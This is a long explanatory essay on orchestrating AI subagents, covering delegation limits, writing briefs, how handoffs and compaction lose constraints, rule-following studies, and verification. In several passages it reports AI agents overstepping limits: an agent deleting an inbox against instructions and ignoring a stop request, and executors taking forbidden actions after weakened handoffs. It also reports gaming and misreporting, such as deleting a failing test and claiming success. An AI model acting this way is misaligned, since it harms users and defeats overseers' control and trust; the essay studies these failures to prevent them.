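A written delegation rule works only if the model follows it. In *Agent ignores explicit /subagent invocation*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user describes typing a command to send work to a particular subagent. Cursor added a delegation instruction to the prompt, but the main agent did the work itself. A reply calls the instruction "a prompt-level hint rather than a hard enforcement". To guarantee the delegation, the harness would have to start the subagent itself.

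Harnesses more often enforce limits in the other direction, by preventing an orchestrator from starting too many subagents. The defaults differ between products:

| Limit | Codex, mid-2026 | Claude Code, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents below the main agent | 1 | 3 |
| Agents open or running at once | 6 | 20 |

Claude Code limits delegation to three layers, fewer than the five in earlier documentation. At the limit, the harness normally withholds the tool for starting subagents, so the last layer has to do its own work. If 20 subagents are already running, starting another fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. But Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session, so an orchestrator could start 100 subagents in five batches of 20.

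The number of agents can multiply with each layer of delegation. If every agent starts three subagents, one layer contains 3 agents and three layers contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. OpenAI warns that raising Codex's depth limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new subagents. Codex also limits the number of open agents, but that wouldn't remove the extra cost.

Spending limits control cost directly, but they can interrupt the work at a bad moment. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers cap an agent's spending or the number of turns in which it uses tools. In one of Anthropic's examples, a cap of two turns would stop an agent after it had read the faulty code but before it fixed the bug. Anthropic also says that its hosted sessions have usually gone slightly over their spending cap by the time they pause. A paused session records "budget_reached"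 as the reason for stopping, so developers can tell the pause from a normal finish.

None of these limits checks whether a particular delegation makes sense. A subagent could pass its whole task to another subagent, which could do the same, until the chain reached the depth limit with no work done. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a guard against this in their coding agent, Volt. A subagent that wants to start another must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it can't name anything to keep, the harness rejects the request and instructs it to do the work itself.

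Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the chain must end even without a fixed depth limit, because the task must shrink at every step. They saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they report no comparison with the guard switched off. The guarantee also depends on subagents answering honestly, since one could claim to keep a trivial part, such as formatting the result, and hand over everything else.

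The guard doesn't apply to the main agent or to an agent that splits its work among parallel subagents. It therefore wouldn't prevent an orchestrator from starting fifty subagents for a simple question, so a developer would need a separate limit on their number.

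## What must a brief say, and what gets lost in a handoff?

A subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, so its brief must contain any information it needs and can't find itself. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, delegating this way is flexible, but its success depends on the orchestrator's wording. A subagent can start work on an incomplete brief without detecting that anything is missing, whereas an ordinary software function returns an error if it lacks a required input.

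### The contents of a brief

Published advice on briefs is fairly consistent. Anthropic's research system required an objective, output format, sources and boundaries. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also recommends stating the success criteria and when to stop and report uncertainty. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides, a subagent must find out why a PDF is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing anything. It stops when it has one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

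A brief for one of the reviewers in the twelve-file review might look like this:

| Part | Line of the brief |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find security faults in four files. The user's request was: "Check the payment service before Friday's release. Ignore the old export code." |
| Inputs | Here are the four file paths. Another reviewer has the login code that these files call. |
| Constraints | Read only. Do not edit files or run the payment service. |
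| Acceptance criteria | Every file has a verdict. Every fault has a line number and an explanation of how an attacker could use it. |
| Return format | File, verdict, line number, fault, reason. |
| When to stop and report | Stop when all four files have a verdict. If you can't open a file, return the error message and mark the file unreviewed. |

Acceptance criteria are checkable conditions that the work must meet to count as finished. Without them, the reviewer could skim the files and report that it found no problems. The last row covers obstacles. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, for example, subagents sometimes failed to report that they had been refused access to a web page.

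In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator briefs a subagent through a delegation tool with fields for the instruction, context from earlier attempts, the model and the tools. Only the instruction and the model are compulsory, so the orchestrator can still send a brief with no context. The orchestrator prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, requires every subagent prompt to be self-contained. It also includes an instruction to resume a subagent that already has the relevant context, which saves explaining the background again. Lu and colleagues let their orchestrator warn a subagent of dead ends by attaching a list of statements already known to be false.

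### Choosing what to include

Language models often misjudge what information a subagent needs. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 commercial models 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The models listed which pieces each role needed in one version of the test and wrote the prompts in the other. A model failed a scenario if it left out a single necessary piece or included a single unnecessary one. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%.

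Models often left out background that several roles shared. They omitted it for 17% to 45% of the reviewers that needed it, depending on how the scenario arranged the roles. They also confused similar files, for example by telling the agents in charge of the plan to write the solution. Many passed on advice about writing prompts, which was useful only to the orchestrator.

Extra information in a brief can do harm. If a coding agent receives private tests meant for the reviewer, it can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. But much of what the benchmark penalizes would probably be harmless repetition. Its scorer also looks for distinctive phrases, so it can fail a good paraphrase. No subagent acted on the prompts, so the pass rates don't show how often the mistakes would harm the subagent's work.

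*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In its harness, an orchestrator interviews a simulated client, and a coding subagent sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. The exact names of the program's input and output fields went missing in about 10% of builds. The problem was worse in weaker models and absent in the strongest.

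A field name is easy to leave out of a summary, but other software may depend on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a document-review program that listed violations but left out a required yes-or-no field, so its output broke the required format on all 50 test cases in each of three trials. Srivastava and colleagues don't attribute this omission to a handoff, but it illustrates how one missing name can make every output invalid.

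### Handoffs in a simulated company

A complete brief can still go to the wrong agent or arrive too early. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent had access to its own department's systems and had to ask colleagues for work in the others. The prompt for the eight operational agents told them to delegate only what fell outside their responsibilities and to "Provide all required context." Their replies had to state what was done, what was not done, and any error.

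The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks. Its agents passed their individual parts about 88% of the time in single-stage tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to three kinds of delegation failure.

Some agents never made a handoff that the task required. One human-resources agent, for example, didn't pass an email and a meeting to the collaboration specialist. The system prompt's instruction to "Prioritize completing tasks independently" may have contributed, since all eight operational agents could use email and calendars themselves.

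Some briefs contained too little information. Agents asked the knowledge-base specialist to create or update an article without sending the article's text. In one case the specialist asked for the text, but the delegating agent ended the process without supplying it.

**Wrong timing or order.** One agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) before creating the branch, and it never repeated the request afterwards. In other tasks, a developer agent wrote the tester's checklist itself and then asked the tester to create it, which failed because the file already existed.

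Yu and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred. However, the knowledge-base specialist passed 64% of the time when it started the task and only 34% when the human-resources agent started it. The tasks may explain some of that difference, but it fits the paper's finding that many of the specialist's failures began with an earlier agent.

The general instruction to provide context was not enough. A more specific one could tell the orchestrator to check that every file and record the brief mentions exists, include any text the subagent must use, and resend the brief after supplying anything missing. The benchmark did not test such an instruction.

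### Mentioning a constraint and keeping it binding

A handoff can contain the right facts and still mislead the next agent. Suppose a reviewer finds that a company can't send a document to a vendor until its security team approves, and that the approval is missing. The agent writing the handoff mentions this but calls the approval a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The next agent acknowledges the missing approval and tries to send the document anyway.

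This example comes from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes between mentioning a constraint and keeping it binding. A binding constraint still rules out certain actions until someone resolves the problem. The paper calls such a constraint a blocker and describes it with four fields: its stop status (whether the action must wait), the unresolved prerequisite, the authority responsible for resolving it, and the fallback the agent may use in the meantime.

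The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with access to the full record first identified the blocker correctly. A second model call then wrote the handoff. An executor, which had the handoff but not the full policy, chose an action from a list. The permissions stayed the same throughout, so any weakening of the blocker had to come from the handoff.

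In the control conditions, the handoff contained the complete blocker. The other conditions encouraged the model to weaken it. Sun, Wang and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, deferred it, or left out information needed to act on it.

| Condition | How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Stated it in full | 0% | 0% |
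| Ownership deferral | Left the missing approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | Shortened it over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Cited an earlier approval or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
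| Compression with a fixed structure | Shortened it but kept the structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Ownership deferral deactivated fewer blockers than multihop compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because a vague summary leaves the executor uncertain, while a deferral lets it decide. Compression with a fixed structure caused no forbidden actions, which suggests that a handoff can be short if it has a set place for each part of the blocker.

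Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose one in 58.3% of episodes with its thinking mode on and 43.1% with it off.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, and most conditions deliberately put pressure on the blocker. A single model response simulated all the stages of multihop compression. The executor also had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that went ahead after a blocker had become a caveat was following its instructions.

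### Repairing the handoff or warning the executor

Sun, Wang and colleagues then tested two kinds of repair on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them with a deactivated blocker. They ran each handoff through two executor setups, for 128 runs per repair. The first kind restored missing fields to the handoff. The second left the handoff unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization.

| Repair | Executor recognized the blocker | Forbidden actions |
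|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Mild prompt to check authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Strict prompt to check authorization | 85.9% | 0% |

Both methods prevented nearly all forbidden actions. But after the authorization prompts, 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker. If another agent later used the same handoff without such a prompt, it could take the forbidden action that the first executor avoided. A test that checked only the final action would miss the flaw in the handoff.

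In a separate test with newly written handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to 0% when the researchers restored only the stop status, but only to 73.4% when they restored only the prerequisite. Telling the executor that approval was missing therefore had little effect unless it was also told to wait. However, the repairs changed status fields in the handoff as well as the text, and restoring the fallback also replaced the recommended action.

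Even if the stop status alone is enough to prevent a forbidden action, the agent needs the other three fields to know what would allow it to continue and whom to ask. The experiment ended after one action, so it couldn't measure this benefit.

Suppose the user of the twelve-file review now asks the orchestrator to fix the faults. One reviewer has left a vague warning: "Be careful with the payment key in file 7. Security may want to look at it first." The orchestrator could rewrite it for the agent making the fixes:

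| Field | Rewritten constraint |
|---|---|
| Stop status | BLOCKED. Do not change or remove the payment key in file 7. |
| Unresolved prerequisite | The security lead has not approved a replacement for this key. Approval for another key does not count. |
| Responsible authority | Only the security lead can approve it. Neither you nor the orchestrator can. |
| Permitted fallback | Fix the other faults in file 7, and list this one as waiting for approval. |

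The sentence about another key guards against a mistake that occurred in the experiment. A summary left out that the approval for one support ticket wasn't transferable, and so carried the approval over to a copy of that ticket.

The orchestrator must also have grounds for writing "BLOCKED". The reviewer wrote only that security "may" want to look at the key, so the orchestrator should first find out whether approval is necessary. Otherwise it would present a guess as a rule, and later agents would have no reason to question it.

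### Losing constraints through compaction

An orchestrator can also lose constraints from its own conversation. When the conversation gets too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. The orchestrator then relies on that summary as a handoff to itself.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, said an OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox despite an instruction to ask first, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. That is her own diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

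*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of loss with seven models and nine tasks. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work followed, then a request that the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was available. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

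The summary seems to cause the rule-breaking, not the length of the conversation. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes, but it never did when the same summary included the rule. Chen also had some models act on summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 episodes. Using a cheaper model to write summaries could therefore make a reliable orchestrator break rules more often.

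Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, where they rose by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, which models often follow without instructions. An orchestrator's rules about which files to leave alone or whose approval to get are more like the spending limit.

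Where a rule appears also matters. In a smaller test, compaction caused no extra violations of rules in the system message, because the harness kept that message intact. Violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. This is a good reason to put permanent limits in the system prompt, but subagents usually don't receive that prompt, so their briefs have to include the limits as well.

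Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Cutting their maximum length from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%, so longer summaries may lose fewer rules. But losses can build up over a long task. In another test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also reports losses for all six models it covers when chains of agents had to infer knowledge from evidence and pass it on in notes.

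One remedy is to ask for a better summary. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* provides an instruction for developers who handle compaction in their own software. It tells the model to preserve six things:

1. problems and how they were handled
2. options that came up, including rejected ones, and the reasons
3. requests, decisions, preferences and constraints, "stated exactly"
4. the current state of the work
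5. anything still open or promised
6. details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names, numbers and exact wording

The instruction prioritizes completeness on these points over brevity. It also tells the model to keep the user's statements close to their original wording and to condense its own explanations much more. That would favor keeping a sentence like Yue's over the agent's account of the emails it had sorted. Anthropic says the model responds well to such guidance but gives no figures for how many constraints the model retains.

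Chen's remedy, called pinning, has the harness store each rule separately and restore it word for word after every compaction, so the rule's survival doesn't depend on the quality of the summary. In the main experiment, this took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations. It didn't make the models too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the full conversation. However, pinning works only if the harness can extract the rule verbatim, and it would miss a preference that the user had implied over several messages.

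### Constraint drift

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, treat losses in handoffs and compaction as cases of a wider problem they call constraint drift. A safety constraint drifts when it stops controlling what agents do, even if its words still appear somewhere in the record. They describe five forms, with examples from coding:

| Form of drift | Example |
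|---|---|
| Memory | "Do not delete outside auth" (the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". |
| Authority | Permission to read files becomes permission to edit the live configuration. |
| Information flow | A secret key ends up in a message between agents. |
| Accountability | The log records that an agent deleted a file but not why it was allowed to. |
| Optimization | An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success. |

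The final answer might look acceptable in all five cases, so Li, Ma and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on reminders in prompts or checks of the final output. They propose storing each constraint as a record with an identity, a version, a scope and a condition that software can test. The harness would check the current record before any critical action instead of relying on an agent's memory of the rule. If an agent tried to delete a test, for example, the harness would block the command regardless of what the brief contained.

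This would protect a constraint even if every summary left it out. But Li, Ma and colleagues have only proposed a design, and its guarantee assumes that every critical action passes through the check and that the software correctly identifies the action's effects. A ban on deleting files in one folder is easy to test this way, but a rule like "don't change more than the user would want" is much harder to test, so the orchestrator would still have to explain it in the brief.

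## Why do agents ignore rules in their system prompt?

In Chen's experiments, agents broke rules that compaction had removed from the conversation, but agents also break rules that are still in their system prompt. For example, an orchestrator may start a fourth reviewer when its prompt allows three, or accept a reported fault without opening the cited line. Researchers have studied three possible causes: the prompt contains too many rules, some of the rules conflict, or the model gives the system prompt too little priority over other messages.

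### Too many rules

Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and following or breaking one rule doesn't affect the others. The probability that it follows all of them is:

**P(all rules) = pⁿ**

At p = 0.98, a model given 30 rules follows all of them about 55% of the time, and a model given 80 rules follows all of them about 20% of the time. The sample prompt for the twelve-file review has about 15 rules.

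| Number of rules | p = 0.95 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46% | 74% | 86% |
| 30 | 21% | 55% | 74% |
| 80 | 2% | 20% | 45% |

The formula also applies to a single rule that an agent must follow many times. If the reviewers report 20 faults and the orchestrator opens each cited line 98% of the time, it has a 67% chance of opening all 20. A long run can therefore contain violations even when the prompt is short.

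Real rules aren't fully independent, so the formula is only an approximation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. Programs checked every answer. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 40.7% of the time on average, and followed all eight in 5.7% of answers. Putting 0.407 into the formula gives less than 0.1% for following all eight.

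Part of the gap comes from averaging, because a few strong models produced many of the perfect answers. Failures can also occur together. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. Failures on most pairs of rules were only weakly linked, but some models tended to get everything right or fail badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, followed 42.1% of rules overall and every rule in 39.4% of its answers.

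The probability p also falls as the list grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested models on up to ten rules for writing text and six for writing code. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), GPT-4o followed a text rule 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when there were ten. The formula predicts that GPT-4o would follow all ten rules in 54% of answers if p = 0.94 and in 20% if p = 0.85, which is close to the actual 21%. A developer who tested each rule separately would therefore greatly overestimate how often the model follows all of them together.

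Some rules are also much harder to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was the only rule, but met a character-count requirement only 62% of the time. One rule like that can cause more failures than several easy ones combined.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 required words, each of which counts as one rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 20 models on the longest list, including 69% of the words. GPT-4o included 94% of the words when given 10, 49% when given 100 and 15% when given 500.

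Newer models have surpassed those results. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at around 750.

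Arize concludes from its test of required words that developers can now write very detailed prompts, but a required word is an unusually easy rule because the model can put it anywhere and has nothing to track afterward. Vasileva tested GPT-5.5 too. Given seven varied rules, it followed all of them in fewer than half of its answers. Twelve of the 15 models in Vasileva's test fell below half with three rules or fewer. Across rule lists of all lengths, models obeyed a ban on a particular word in 90% of checks but produced the right number of paragraphs in only 40%. Compliance fell fastest for rules that a model had to keep track of throughout its answer.

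The two tests also score answers differently. A report with 99% of 5,000 words still lacks 50 of them, so it would count as a complete failure under Vasileva's stricter measure. Which measure suits an orchestrator depends on the rule. Omitting one optional detail from a brief may not matter, but a single edit to a forbidden file does.

*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications, which are closer to an orchestrator's prompt. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints each, and *AGENTIF* reports that compliance generally falls as length or the number of constraints increases. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Kutomanov, and models had particular trouble with tool descriptions and complex combinations of constraints. Orchestrator prompts contain many of both, including conditional rules such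 as "If a report leaves out a file, send that file back", which the orchestrator can follow only if it notices that a file is missing.

Kutomanov also summarizes a study by Eliav that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and checked their answers with a program. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. According to the formula, even a model that follows each rule with probability p = 0.94 would follow all 80 less than 1% of the time.

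Kutomanov's own experiment used the simplest rules possible, each an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule was harder to understand than the rest. From about 640,000 attempted replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could handle 37 to 38 rules at a 95% success rate, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needed replacing. The estimate adds up the penalties for all the rules, so it doesn't mean that any one rule's success rate drops to 95% at the 38th. Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and warns against assuming that other models behave the same way.

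### The order and format of rules

Developers often put their most important rules first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested whether a rule's position matters by comparing errors in the first and last thirds of each list. With 100 rules, GPT-4.1 mini made 3.4 times as many errors in the last third as in the first. Across models, the difference was greatest at around 150 to 200 rules. It shrank in longer lists because the models were omitting required words throughout the list.

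Some of the high ratios are based on very few errors. OpenAI's o3, with its reasoning effort set to high, had a ratio of 2.3 at 250 rules, but it missed only five or six words per report.

Vasileva found almost no relationship between a rule's position and whether models followed it. This is compatible with the results of Jaroslawicz and colleagues, since Vasileva's lists had at most 12 rules and Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found little position bias in their shortest lists. In Kutomanov's experiment, too, position made almost no difference among the first eight rules, but models became less likely to follow rules further down the list.

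The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. Kutomanov cites a study of required words by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4 favored words early in the list and Llama 3 8B favored later ones. Eliav found that no format worked best for every model, and that neither the system prompt nor the user's message was consistently the better place for the rules. Format and placement both mattered less than the number of rules.

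Reordering the 15 rules in the sample prompt would therefore probably make little difference. In a prompt with 150 rules, a model is usually more likely to follow the important ones if they are near the beginning, though this is worth testing on the model in use.

### Rules that conflict

The sample prompt tells the orchestrator to sort the twelve files into three groups of four and to keep files that call each other in the same group. If five files call each other, the orchestrator can't follow both rules, and the prompt is at fault for whichever one it breaks.

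In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call a contradiction like this a hard conflict. They also describe soft conflicts, in which following both rules is possible but difficult, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating a word. They built a benchmark with up to ten rules per prompt and removed the hard conflicts they could identify. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the rules when a prompt had two and 66% when it had ten.

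To test whether soft conflicts were responsible, the researchers had the model attempt every pair of rules separately and counted how often it broke at least one. Each prompt's conflict score was the sum of these counts for all its pairs, divided by its number of rules. The score averaged 0.24 for two rules and 2.03 for ten. Prompts with higher scores had lower compliance, though the relationship was weaker in longer lists.

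The score rises largely because longer lists contain more pairs. In a list of ten, each rule belongs to nine pairs instead of one, so the score would grow about ninefold even if the pairs were no harder. The ten-rule score of 2.03 divided by nine is 0.23, almost the same as the score for two rules. A rule that is hard by itself also raises the score of every pair it belongs to. Soft conflicts may well explain part of the decline, but the score can't separate their effect from the difficulty of individual rules.

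A code-style example in Kutomanov's review suggests how much extra rules can reduce compliance with an existing one. When the only rule was to keep lines within 79 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other style rules, compliance with the line limit fell to 2% and 20%. The other rules included adding a license notice and a description of each function. Both add text that could easily run past the limit, which may be why compliance fell so far.

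Conflicts are harder to notice when the rules come from different places, as with Claude Code's "use proactively" label and the reported built-in rule against unrequested subagents. A developer can resolve many conflicts by stating which rule takes priority. In the sample prompt, adding one sentence would resolve the conflict: "If a set of related files doesn't fit in a group of four, make the groups uneven."

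### When a user contradicts the system prompt

A model may follow the system prompt until a user asks for something else. Developers usually expect the system prompt to take precedence, an ordering that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. When the two conflict, a model that follows the system prompt may do so because that prompt comes first, rather than because it has more authority.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these explanations with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. They ran each pair in four arrangements, then swapped the two instructions and ran them again. For one pair, the arrangements look like this:

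| Arrangement | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| System only | Answer in JSON | The task |
| User only | None | Answer in plain English, then the task |
| Conflict | Answer in JSON | Answer in plain English, then the task |
| Same-message control | None | Both instructions, then the task |

The effect of the system prompt is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the system instruction, minus the share of controls in which it follows the first instruction. If a model followed the system prompt in 60% of conflicts and the first instruction in 60% of controls, the effect would be zero.

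All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the instructions themselves were easy. The effect of the system prompt varied widely:

| Model | Effect of the system prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 |
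| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

Moving an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt made the last three models less likely to follow it in a conflict. Gemma 3's effect was almost zero, probably because its chat format has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software adds the text to the user's message. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B is the largest of the eight models and has a strong negative effect.

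Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity just before it answered to predict which instruction it would follow. A simple classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for predictions based only on which instructions conflicted and how they were worded. When the researchers directly changed that internal activity on four of the conflicts, the share of usable answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. The model therefore has an internal signal that distinguishes the two outcomes, even though it usually follows the user. The experiment doesn't explain why training led some models to favor the system prompt instead.

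These conflicts concerned format, language and style, and several of the models are small or old. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including commercial ones, on a wider range of system rules. When the user's request conflicted with a rule, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When the request was compatible with the rule, they passed 96.6% of the tests. In conflicts, GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt 98.3% of the time, while Qwen 3 235B did so 60.4% of the time.

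Rules about tools, which matter most for an orchestrator, produced very uneven results:

| System rule | Average compliance in conflicts |
|---|---|
| Do not use any tool | 53.2% |
| Use only the permitted tools | 70.4% |
| Do not use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Do not use a tool with certain inputs | 91.5% |

A rule like "Do not edit any file" resembles the ban on one tool, but 89.5% is too low if an edit would do serious damage. Models also did slightly worse when the user asked for the forbidden behavior indirectly. If the system prompt banned the word "example", for instance, a user might ask for "a couple of examples". A user could similarly ask an orchestrator to "get this release ready by Friday" without mentioning that this would require edits.

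### Which remedies work?

Removing rules has the most predictable benefit. By the formula, cutting a prompt from 80 rules to 30 at p = 0.98 raises the chance of full compliance from 20% to 55%. Reaching 55% with all 80 rules would require p to exceed 0.992. *AgentIF* recommends dividing a task so that each part has shorter instructions. An orchestrator can do this by giving reviewers the rules about reading code and keeping only the rules about coordination, although it must then pass the reviewers' rules on intact.

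But prompts tend to grow, because developers add a rule after each failure and rarely delete one. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) studies files of standing instructions for coding agents and argues that they grow because deleting a rule seems risky once nobody remembers why it exists. In the paper's mathematical model, some fraction of the rules is never deleted, so the file grows indefinitely. If a team adds two rules with every code change and 30% of them become permanent, 100 changes leave 60 rules that nobody will remove.

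Writing the reason beside each rule would help with this. A developer who reads "Do not run the payment service, because the test version charges real cards" knows to remove the rule once someone fixes the test version. A reason might also help the model apply the rule to a case its author didn't foresee, but these studies don't test whether models follow explained rules more often. In a related task, Elder and colleagues asked a model to correct its rule violations, and adding an explanation of each violation made the corrections slightly less effective.

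Better evidence supports repeating a rule near the point where it applies. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which users added requirements over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Kutomanov also cites an experiment in which Mittal had models follow formatting rules while solving other tasks. Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

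A harness can do the same for an orchestrator. Claude Code already does this at its subagent limit, where the error comes with an instruction not to retry. In the twelve-file review, the harness could add "Open the cited line before you accept any fault" to each report as it arrives. It should add only the rules that apply at that moment, since repeating the whole list would use more tokens without reducing the number of rules.

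Firmer wording helps models follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain rule with a version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it and closed some loopholes. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B improved from 33.1% to 70.6%. A third version also prescribed the wording of the refusal, and the average fell to 85.0%. Compliance now required the right refusal as well as obedience to the rule, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that models broke the original rule more often. Firm wording can also lead an agent to refuse changes that the user is entitled to make, so a prompt that limits the orchestrator to three reviewers should specify whether the user may ask for more.

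Asking models to plan their answers around the rules made no consistent difference in Vasileva's tests. Asking them to check and revise their answers raised the share that followed every rule by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change it for Claude Opus 4.7. Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt followed every rule. This raised success by at most 22 to 24 points, less than half the gain expected if the attempts were independent. A model that breaks a rule once is likely to break it again on the same prompt, so an orchestrator that keeps sending work back with the same instructions may gain little.

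Programs can check some rules more reliably than models can. Kutomanov reports that when Harada and colleagues tested answers against ten rules, a judge model approved 65.7% as fully compliant, while programs approved only 21.3%. Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write five corrected versions of each answer. The share of rules followed rose from 66% to 70% when a model that judged compliance with 73% accuracy chose the best version, and to 75% when programs chose it.

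If a program reliably enforces 50 of a prompt's 80 rules, only the other 30 depend on the model, so the formula gives the same result as if the 50 had been deleted. In the twelve-file review, a program could check that each brief contains the user's exact request, that the orchestrator opened the cited line before accepting a fault, and that all twelve files have a verdict. It couldn't easily check whether a fault "looks urgent", so the rule about urgent faults should stay in the prompt, with a reason and perhaps an example.

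## Do instructions to verify lead to better checking?

A brief instruction to verify work doesn't specify what the agent should look at or what would count as a fault. In Vasileva's tests, asking models to check and revise their answers had mixed results. How many faults a checker finds depends largely on what evidence it has and whether it would have made the same mistakes.

### Three kinds of checking

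An agent can check its own work, or the check can come from a separate agent or a program such as a test. Suppose a reviewer in the twelve-file review believes that file 4 lets one customer read another customer's invoices.

| Kind of check | Example | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The reviewer rereads file 4 before reporting the fault. | The code, the brief and its own earlier reasoning | It may repeat the misreading that led to the report. |
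| Separate agent | The orchestrator opens the cited line. | The report and any files it opens | It may lack context that the reviewer had. |
| Test or program | A script logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. | The software's actual response | It covers only the cases its author thought of. |

An orchestrator doesn't automatically have evidence independent of its subagents. If it only rereads a subagent's report, it is judging whether the explanation is convincing, and confident writing can mislead a judge. Opening the line the report cites gives it evidence that the subagent didn't write.

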